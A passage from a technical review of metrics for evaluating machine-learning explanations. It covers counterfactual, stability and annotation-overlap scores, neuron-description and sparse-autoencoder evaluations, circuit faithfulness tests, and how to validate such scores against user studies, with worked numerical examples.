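Even with an agreed scale, a small change may be hard to make. If the lender would approve the applicant if they were five years younger, the counterfactual has a sparsity of 1 but is useless as advice. Another counterfactual might require closing a card, moving a payment date and correcting an old address. Its sparsity is 3, but the applicant could make all three changes in a week.

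Nauta and colleagues describe a remedy that assigns each feature a cost. In a simple version, the score is

cost = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

where cᵢ is infinite for a change that nobody can make, such as getting younger. The size of a change counts as well, since raising an income by $5,000 is probably easier than raising it by $50,000. The costs are further settings, and they vary between people. An hourly worker may be able to take extra shifts, while someone on a fixed salary can't. But these settings at least concern something the user cares about. Liedeker and colleagues write that current metrics do not capture how easily people can act on a counterfactual. This is true of the seven they computed, but the cost scores in the review by Nauta and colleagues are an attempt to do so.

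### Other scores for counterfactual explanations

The other five scores concern the kind of change. Diversity uses normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two features are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

| Score | How the evaluator computes it | Free choices, with the values used by Liedeker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from x′ to its k nearest neighbours in the training data | Norm (p = 1), number of neighbours (k = 5) |
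| Diversity | Average of 1 − NMI over all pairs of changed features | How to estimate and normalise the mutual information |
| Oracle score | Model's probability for the new class, times a second classifier's probability for it | Second classifier (a random forest) |
| Trust score | Average distance to the k nearest examples of the closest other class, divided by the same distance for the predicted class | Norm (p = 1), number of neighbours (k = 3) |
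| Completeness | Share of the importance of the top k features that belongs to the changed ones | Attribution method (SHAP), number of features (k = 5) |

Lower closeness means the explanation is nearer to real data. Higher diversity means the changes are less related to each other, a higher oracle score means more agreement between classifiers, a higher trust score means a clearer case of the new class, and higher completeness means more of the important features were changed.

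Closeness, the oracle score and the trust score all assume that a good counterfactual looks like a real member of the new class. This is reasonable, because a model may change its answer on a nonsensical input that no applicant could match. But an auditor may be looking for this behaviour. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who enters their name in capital letters. The counterfactual "enter your name in capitals" is accurate, and the auditor would want to know about it. Yet if the model gives approval a probability of 0.95 and the second classifier gives it 0.10, the oracle score is only 0.095, while a counterfactual to which both classifiers give 0.70 scores 0.49.

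Diversity can favour changes that nobody could make. Someone who stays in a job for two more years also gets two years older. A counterfactual that changes both job tenure and age has low diversity because the two features are related, but changing only one of them would describe an impossible future. Diversity is undefined for a counterfactual that changes only one feature, because there are no pairs of changed features to average.

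Completeness depends on the attributions being right. It also conflicts with sparsity, since changing every feature gives perfect completeness and the worst sparsity. The score is also sensitive to k. If the five most important features have importances of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, a counterfactual that changes only the first has a completeness of 1 for k = 1 and 0.33 for k = 5.

All seven scores can also mislead if the evaluator leaves out failed searches. Liedeker and colleagues used a search method that found a valid counterfactual, one that changes the model's output, for 755 of 1,625 test cases in a mushroom dataset, 211 of 423 in one on obesity and 25 of 60 in one on heart disease. An average over valid counterfactuals would therefore cover fewer than half of the cases in each dataset. A method that fails on hard inputs could have a better average proximity than one that finds distant counterfactuals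 for them. The scores were also mostly only weakly related to the ratings that Liedeker and colleagues collected from people.

### Stability under small changes

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the standard one. With R(x) for the attribution of input x,

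max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖R(y) − R(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x

The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two attributions. Lower values are better, because a user who sees very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs has reason to distrust the explanations.

Evaluators choose the radius r and the measure of distance. They can rarely check every input within the radius, so they sample inputs at random, and the largest change they find can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. They can also use the average change instead of the largest. If one method's attribution changes by 0.1 at each of ten neighbouring inputs, and another's changes by 0.9 at one and not at all at the other nine, the second has a slightly lower average change (0.09 against 0.10) but a much higher maximum (0.9 against 0.1). *Evaluating Local Explainability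 Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends also checking the maximum when a single bad case could do harm.

Comparing methods is even harder because their attributions may have different ranges, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out. Dividing all of a method's attributions by 100 divides its max-sensitivity by 100 without changing any ranking of features.

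Yeh and colleagues raise two objections to max-sensitivity, their own score. A method that returns the same attribution for every input scores 0, the best possible value, although it explains nothing. If the model itself is sensitive to small changes in the input, a faithful explanation has to be sensitive too.

A model with two inputs illustrates both objections. Its output is whichever of a and b is larger.

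| Input | Output | Effect per unit of a tiny change in a and in b | Shares of the output | Constant method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.01, b = 1.00 | 1.01 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.50 | 7, −3 |
| a = 1.00, b = 1.01 | 1.01 | 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.51 | 7, −3 |
| Change in the attribution | | 1.41 | 0.014 | 0 |

The constant method gets the best stability score, although its numbers are meaningless. The attribution in the third column changes completely and is correct both times, because a tiny change affects the output only through the larger input. The fourth column uses the bank's method for credit refusals with a reference of zero. Its shares are also correct, but they hardly change. Whether a faithful explanation should be stable here depends on which question the user asked.

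Some evaluators count only neighbours for which the model's output stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues include this condition in their definition, and Nauta and colleagues pass on the advice to check it. The condition would not help here because the output is 1.01 in both rows.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* tested the same point on trained models. Critics of attribution methods often look for two texts with nearly the same meaning and the same predicted label but different attributions, and conclude that the method is unreliable. The paper argues that the model may have processed the two texts differently. With only two labels, even unrelated reasoning would give the same label half the time.

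To show this without using an attribution method, the experiment used a model with two parts. The first part selected some of the words, and the second chose the label after seeing only those words, so a different selection meant that the label was based on different information. The model selected 20% of the words in film-review sentences. The researchers then replaced up to 10% of the words in each sentence, keeping the meaning similar and the label the same, and searched for the replacements that changed the selection most. In 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version whose selected words had no overlap with those selected from the original sentence, counting synonyms as identical. When they replaced up to 20% of the words, they found such a version for 50.5% of the sentences.

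These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording changes what a model uses. They still work as a reply to the critics, who also search for worst cases. The paper suggests testing attribution methods on models trained to resist such small changes, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. A change in the attribution is then better evidence against the method, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing, less robust model.

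Yeh and colleagues answer their own objections by saying that evaluators should not minimise sensitivity by itself. They reduce sensitivity by smoothing, which averages the attributions for many slightly altered copies of the input, and check how this affects infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes. They prove that smoothing can lower both under certain conditions. The table shows results for ImageNet photographs, where lower values are better. "Square" is an attribution that they computed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed.

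| Method | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Square | 1.33 | | 0.04 | |

Smoothing cut sensitivity by roughly half or more and did not worsen infidelity. But Square, which had by far the lowest infidelity, was also the least stable. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together up to a point, but the most stable explanation is not necessarily the most faithful.

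*Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies the real conflict as one between accuracy at a single input and average accuracy around it. In the model that returns the larger of a and b, two nearby inputs can have the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Smoothing over changes much larger than 0.01 turns both into roughly (0.5, 0.5), which describes the area around the two inputs well but misstates the effect of a tiny change at either one.

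### Overlap with annotated words and facts

Some datasets come with explanations that people wrote or marked. In HotpotQA, a model receives a question and the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles, and returns an answer together with the sentences that support it. Annotators have marked the sentences they consider necessary. The evaluator compares the two sets:

precision = selected sentences that the annotators marked / all selected sentences

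recall = selected sentences that the annotators marked / all marked sentences

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The same formulas work for words or pixels. To apply them to an attribution, the evaluator first has to turn its numbers into a set, for instance by keeping the top ten words, which adds a setting to choose.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, give the example of a question asking for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The annotators marked a sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the desert's area. A model answered correctly, but as its explanation it selected the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, although the reader cannot check the answer. Conversely, if a model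 gives a wrong answer and selects exactly the sentences that led to it, the explanation could help a user notice the mistake, but its F1 may be 0 because the annotators marked only evidence for the correct answer.

For explanations in free text, evaluators often use BLEU, a score from machine translation. It compares the generated text with a reference text written by a person. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. Then

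BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where B is below 1 if the generated text is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. The assumption is that good explanations use similar wording. In an example that Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, take from an existing dataset, a person explains why a man must be touching a truck: "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Inserting "not" before "touching" reverses the meaning and still gives a BLEU of 0.79. "He has to touch the truck to lean on it" gets 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Some versions of BLEU add a small correction to avoid zeros, but the order of these two explanations would stay the same.

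Schuff, Adel and Vu also proposed a score that needs no annotations, the answer-location score or LocA. It checks whether the model's answer appears in the sentences it selected. If I answers lie inside the selected sentences, O lie outside and A is the total number of answers,

LocA = I / (A + O)

A higher LocA score is better. One existing model had 67.5% of its answers inside its explanations and 11.6% outside, so its LocA was 0.60. The remaining answers were in neither group, which can happen because HotpotQA answers may come from article titles, which never count as supporting sentences.

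LocA would penalize the Ghanzi explanation for lacking the answer, but a model can get a perfect score by selecting every sentence. In their 2022 paper, Schuff and colleagues tested an artificial system that gave correct answers and returned every sentence from all ten articles as its explanation. Its LocA was 1.00, but its joint F1, which combines the overlap for answers with the overlap for sentences, was 0.12. For that paper they also had to search for text matching the answer instead of using its exact position, so a short answer such as a year could match a sentence unrelated to the question.

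The 2020 paper pairs LocA with a test that removes up to k selected sentences and, separately, up to k unselected ones, then compares how many answers change in each case. This test might not detect a system that selects every sentence, because there would be no unselected sentences to remove.

### The hospital stamp

Overlap scores are most misleading when researchers present them as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Many of the pneumonia cases in its training data came from one hospital, which prints a stamp in the corner of each picture, and the classifier has learned to rely on the stamp. In one picture, a doctor has marked a shadow on the lung, and the classifier's output is 0.90. Replacing the shadow with healthy tissue lowers the output to 0.88, while replacing the stamp with ordinary background lowers it to 0.20.

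| Explanation | Fall in output when removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow on the lung | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explanation that names the stamp is right about the classifier but gets the lowest possible F1, while the one that names the shadow gets a perfect F1 and hides the classifier's reliance on the stamp.

Real models can rely on parts of an input that a person would not mark. Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. In one version, they replaced the animal with one of the wrong class 60% of the time, so the caption predicted the class better. The classifier was then 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate, no better than guessing, with the animal alone. An annotator would mark the animal, so an explanation that correctly marked the caption would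 have an F1 of 0.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* argues that networks don't reach decisions the way people do, so human annotations can't serve as the correct answer in a test of faithfulness. As evidence, the researchers trained a model on reading-comprehension tasks with four possible answers, then deleted the questions from the test. Although a person would mark the question as essential, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence.

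The experiment is weak evidence because the answer may stay the same without the question for two reasons: the model ignored the question, or the passage and options were also enough by themselves. A text without a question is also an out-of-distribution input for this model. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the experiment. Schuff and colleagues describe replacing a model with one that works differently while keeping the explanation the same. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it may no longer be faithful. Its overlap with an annotation also stays the same, so overlap can't measure faithfulness.

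*Logic Traps* concedes that agreement with annotators can be informative. Many attribution methods never see the annotations, so a match may come from the model. High overlap is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, though low overlap doesn't count against it. High overlap still has to be compared with a control, because an edge filter can also match annotated objects.

Overlap scores are easier to justify when the stated goal is to measure plausibility. Nauta and colleagues list agreement with prior knowledge as a legitimate property of explanations, provided that evaluators report it separately from correctness. Someone who uses a question-answering service may want sentences that prove the answer and not care how the network found it, so comparing the selected sentences with annotated ones makes sense for this purpose. This comparison still assumes that annotators choose the sentences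 users find convincing or helpful, and the ratings that Schuff and colleagues collected mostly correlated only weakly with such scores.

Annotations can also help evaluate the model. If a removal test has already shown that the classifier relies on the stamp, an F1 of 0 means that it uses evidence that a doctor would not. The hospital then has a reason to retrain the classifier, but not to replace the explanation method.

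## Scores for explanations of a network's internal parts

An attribution can show that the pneumonia classifier relied on the hospital stamp, but not which parts of the network detect the stamp or what those parts do next. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the parts themselves, mostly in language models. Researchers often write a short description of what one part responds to, such as "days of the week". They also look for circuits, subsets of a model's components that supposedly carry out a task. They score both kinds of explanation with formulas. As with attributions, there is no known correct explanation of an ordinary network to check them against.

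### Predicting activations from a description

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron returns a number for every token, called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds the activations x of a whole layer from a few directions out of a large stock:

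x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m, with most of the z equal to 0

Each direction d is a learned feature (as opposed to an input feature such as a word), and its z is that feature's activation.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the simulation score for descriptions of neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, which Bills and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL, a fairly small language model:

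1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these texts and their activations to GPT-4, a much larger model, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to a "simulator", also a large language model, which predicts the neuron's activation for every token in a set of evaluation texts.
4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones.

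The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 2 get a perfect 1 if the real activations are 0, 0, 4 and 1.

The evaluator has to choose the texts for step 3. A neuron may be inactive on nearly all of a random sample, which leaves little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix texts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

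Correlation does not show whether the description captures what the neuron does for the model. Bills and colleagues had a more direct test, the ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means that the replacement made no difference, and 0 means that the description was no more useful than the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, in case the two large models were communicating in a way that people can't follow.

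### A description that fits only the strongest activations

EleutherAI, a research group that published scores that take less compute in 2024, gives the example of a learned feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 texts, and the feature is active on 100 of them. The 20 strongest activations are all on "don't stop", and the other 80 are on "won't stop". The word "stop" appears in 400 of the 10,000 texts. Precision is the fraction of texts matching a description of the feature that also activate it, and recall is the fraction of activating texts that match the description.

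| Description | Fits the top 20 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Chance that five random texts reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 4% |
| "stop" | 20 of 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 14% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

All three descriptions look perfect on the top 20 texts, although one misses 80 of the 100 activating texts. Adding five random texts seldom helps, because the texts that would reveal an error are rare. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes most human evaluations of such descriptions for using only the inputs with the highest activations.

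EleutherAI's scores treat the description as a classifier. For the detection score, the evaluator sorts the activating texts into ten groups by activation strength, draws five from each, and adds 20 random texts that don't activate the feature. A language model reads the description and predicts which texts activate the feature. The score is the model's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and non-activating texts that it classifies correctly. If the model applied the description without mistakes, "stop" after "don't" would score 0.60, because it fits only the top two groups. The low score reflects how narrow the description is. But "stop" alone would score about 0.98, since only 3% of the non-activating texts contain the word.

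For the fuzzing score, the model is given activating texts with some tokens marked and has to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Both scores are much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million learned features with a small commercial model would cost $125, compared with $4,700 for simulation. The average of the two scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. EleutherAI regards this as a sanity check rather than proof, because it doesn't consider simulation scores correct either. It also reports that the model "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked texts in the fuzzing task.

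EleutherAI admits that its scores are still too lenient toward broad descriptions, and suggests taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar features. In the example, these might all contain "stop" after some other word. The description "stop" would wrongly match every one of them, so its score would fall from 0.98 to 0.50, while the score for "stop" after "don't" would stay at 0.60. The ranking of these two incomplete descriptions therefore depends on which counterexamples are used. EleutherAI had not fully developed this method, because its version did not properly account for features that are active together.

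Some learned features can't be described well by the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found one that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation but made the model more likely to produce words such as "she" and "her". A correct description of that effect would still fail a test based on activating texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this with an intervention score, which evaluates a description by what happens when the researcher changes the feature.

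### Errors in high-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence using each. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether the activating words fit the description. By their own check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

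The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. One neuron described as responding to "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" but not on "2003". The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not indicate fewer errors among these descriptions. However, all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, which makes this result weaker evidence against the simulation score.

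Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high score. The simulation score used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description says "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that it appears in the five random texts, so the error would rarely lower the score. In Huang and colleagues' own test, half of the examples would contain "2001", so the description's precision would be 0.5.

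The audit's results also depend on its own settings. It gives rare and common words equal weight. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, the same description would have a precision of 0.9 there. It also treats the neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so a weak response counts as much as a strong one. OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The audit tests the stronger claim that the neuron is active on all the matching words and no others, which is how many readers would understand a description such as "four-digit years".

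Many descriptions are too vague to test precisely. Over 30% of those in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may work better.

They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and took the neurons described as responding to years. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones produced when the prompt said 2000 instead of 2023. If these neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. Across tasks involving numbers, verbs, places and times, neurons selected by their descriptions did about as well as randomly selected ones, except for a modest advantage on numbers. Neurons selected by how closely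 their activations followed the relevant words did much better. This counts against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, though OpenAI had already acknowledged that its descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not its later effects.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all published scores for neuron descriptions compare two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each input and one of whether each input fits the description. This let them test 18 scores in the same way.

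Both tests start with a description that is correct or the best available. The Missing Labels Test changes a random half of the "fits" labels to "doesn't fit", as if the description were too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds "fits" labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A reasonable score should fall in both tests. The tests cover real neurons from image and language models, and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of neurons in every test.

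The table gives the results for real neurons. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. This column shows how consistently each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A value of 1 is perfect.

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
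| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either). Correlation passes or fails depending on how the inputs are sampled, and it fails with top-and-random sampling, the kind Bills and colleagues used. Most failures occur when the concept is rare. If nearly every input neither fits the description nor activates the neuron, a few hundred wrong labels hardly change the accuracy.

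Random labels are an artificial kind of error, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the extra labels with real broader categories. They describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the "stop" example shows why. Suppose the feature's activation is 10 on the 20 strongest texts and 1 on the other 80, and the simulator predicts the same value for every text that fits the description. Over all 10,000 texts, "stop" after "don't" has a correlation of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.33, while the complete description has a correlation of 0.61 and an F1 of 1. The Missing Labels Test can't detect that correlation favors the incomplete description, because the test removes labels at random and the labels missing here all belong to weak activations.

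Whether this is a fault in the correlation depends on what the description is for. EleutherAI notes that weak activations tend to be less related to what a learned feature represents, which would justify giving them less weight. But F1 is the better score for someone who wants to know everything that activates the feature, because they need the complete description.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

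Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with its initial weights, before any training
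- the model with its trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives every token a fresh random embedding each time it appears.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 learned features per autoencoder, and computed fuzzing scores. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Several other measures of autoencoder quality showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. They also cite earlier work in which description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

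The control is informative because it failed despite using trained weights. Random weights process the same token the same way every time, so a learned feature in a random network can respond reliably to the word "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is then correct, and its high score is justified. In the control, the same word has a different representation each time it appears, so no description of the text can predict the activations. The fuzzing score therefore detects whether a description matches a regular pattern, but a high average doesn't show that training produced the pattern or that the model uses it.

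Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features that autoencoders learn from trained and random networks. They used entropy, as in the complexity score for attributions, to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread across tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features there respond to more abstract things, but stayed lower in the random models. High entropy alone is not enough to show that features are abstract, because the control had high entropy in every layer. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random network alongside those for the trained one.

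They say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that they object to using averages as proof. They tested one family of models and one main dataset. A random baseline also can't show whether a particular description is right. If a trained and a random network both score 0.8, the next step is to examine what the features respond to.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they froze the directions at random values, and in another they froze the weights that determine when each learned feature is active. They trained the rest of the autoencoder in both. In a third version, the directions could move, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. The scores come mainly from Gemma-2-2B,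 a small Google model.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success in editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They conclude that these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, and suggest using the partly random versions as a routine check. However, an autoencoder with random directions can still learn when to activate each feature, and even a random combination of activations in a trained model may respond to something real, so a good description score for such a feature could be correct. The near-tie in scores is stronger evidence against the claim that fully trained autoencoders have found the model's own units of computation, because random directions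 are unlikely to match those units.

Korznikov and colleagues tested that claim more directly on artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the directions. How far this applies to language models depends on whether their activations really are sums of such directions.

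### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

A circuit is a claim about several components working together. The best-known example concerns GPT-2 and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". The researchers who proposed this circuit tested it by leaving its components alone and replacing the activations of all the others. Let M be the full model's output for a word before conversion to a probability, and F the output with everything outside the circuit replaced:

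faithfulness = 100% × [F(correct name) − F(wrong name)] / [M(correct name) − M(wrong name)]

If the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4 and the circuit alone by 3.5, the score is 87.5%. The original study reported 87%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain, so it is no better than a score of 100%. The full model always scores exactly 100%, so the score is informative only for a much smaller circuit.

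*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that the evaluator makes in such a test, including which parts to replace, what values to replace them with, and at which tokens. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices. It then changes the test for the circuit above.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
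|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, but not significantly when replacing connections |
| Replace activations at every token instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of taking the percentage of the averages | Higher |

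Some versions gave scores well above 100%, including the one that Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to what the original researchers claimed about their circuit. That version replaced connections at specific tokens.

An example shows the effect of the last row. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 5 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit favours it by 4 and 1. The percentages are 80% and 200%, which average 140%, but dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 91%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can produce enormous percentages, which probably explains why Miller and colleagues saw some in the tens of thousands. The score varied widely between prompts even without these outliers. A circuit that scored 0% on half of the prompts and 200% on the other half would average 100% without matching the model on any of them,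 so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

As with replacement values for inputs, the value used to replace a removed component's activations can change what the test measures. Setting activations to zero deletes everything the component contributes. The original study instead used average activations from similar sentences with three different names, which keeps whatever those sentences have in common. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and averages if that step is taken for granted and the question is how the model selects the right name.

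Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a written program. At each position, the program returns the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the position information and breaks the program. An earlier study treated the circuit required when connections are set to zero as correct, and found that three automatic search methods failed to recover it fully. Those methods used or approximated replacement from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the circuit required under that kind of replacement as correct, and applied all three methods to connections,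 each recovered it perfectly.

So even someone who knows the whole program can't identify a single correct circuit until they decide whether handling positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, state which task the circuit should perform, and match the test to the claim, so a circuit specified as a set of connections should be tested by replacing connections. They don't propose one standard test, and their advice settles only some of the choices in the table. For example, the number of prompts in the average doesn't depend on the task. If a score keeps rising as the evaluator adds prompts, that is a measurement problem that a clearer claim about the circuit would not fix.

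## Checking scores against user studies

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered computed scores most appropriate for models already validated with people. Researchers can also validate a score with people by computing it for a set of explanations, measuring how people rate or use those explanations, and checking whether the two correlate. Few have done so, and most of them found a weak correlation. The details of these studies matter because a weak correlation can come from a poor score or a poor test.

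### How to validate a score

Suppose a lender uses sparsity, the number of changed features, to choose between counterfactual explanations for rejected applicants, and wants to know whether sparsity has anything to do with how well applicants understand them. Schuff and colleagues recommend checking such scores against ratings, task performance or completion times. A full check along these lines would go as follows:

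1. Name the property and the users. "Applicants can say what they would have to change" is something researchers can test, and the result may not hold for loan officers.
2. Choose explanations that vary widely, preferably from several methods, and include some bad ones.
3. Fix the settings and compute the scores.
4. Collect ratings, or give people a task and measure how well they do it.
5. Estimate how reliable the human results are, for example from the agreement between raters.
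6. Relate the scores to the human results, usually with a correlation.
7. Test the relation on new explanations and new people, and again after the score has been in use for a while.

Step 2 includes bad explanations for comparison. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations, whatever their quality, make people more satisfied than no explanation does. A study that only compares an explanation with none therefore can't show that the explanation is good.

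Noisy ratings can hide a real relation. If ρ is the reliability of one rater's judgments, the average of k raters has a reliability of

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and researchers can expect to observe the true correlation multiplied by √ρₖ, assuming that the score itself is perfectly repeatable. The table uses an invented reliability of 0.1 for a single rater and a true correlation of 0.6.

| Raters per explanation | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation |
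|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A lack of variety among the explanations also lowers the correlation. If a score and a rating correlate at 0.7 over all explanations, the correlation drops to about 0.28 among explanations whose scores are only 30% as spread out. This is likely to happen when all the explanations come from one method or from the few best systems.

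A large number of participants can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A study that correlates average results for six attribution methods has six data points, however many people take part. With so few points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

How strongly a score needs to correlate with user ratings depends on what the score is for. If the data are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5, the better-scored of two randomly picked explanations also has the better rating two times out of three. That may be enough to discard the worst of a thousand candidates during development, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two methods for a hospital.

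Some researchers already run small checks of this kind. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting explanations, an associate professor described collecting human annotations for a small part of a dataset and comparing them with automated evaluations of the rest. Another interviewee trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgment, which checks the score against only one rater.

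### Scores and performance on a task

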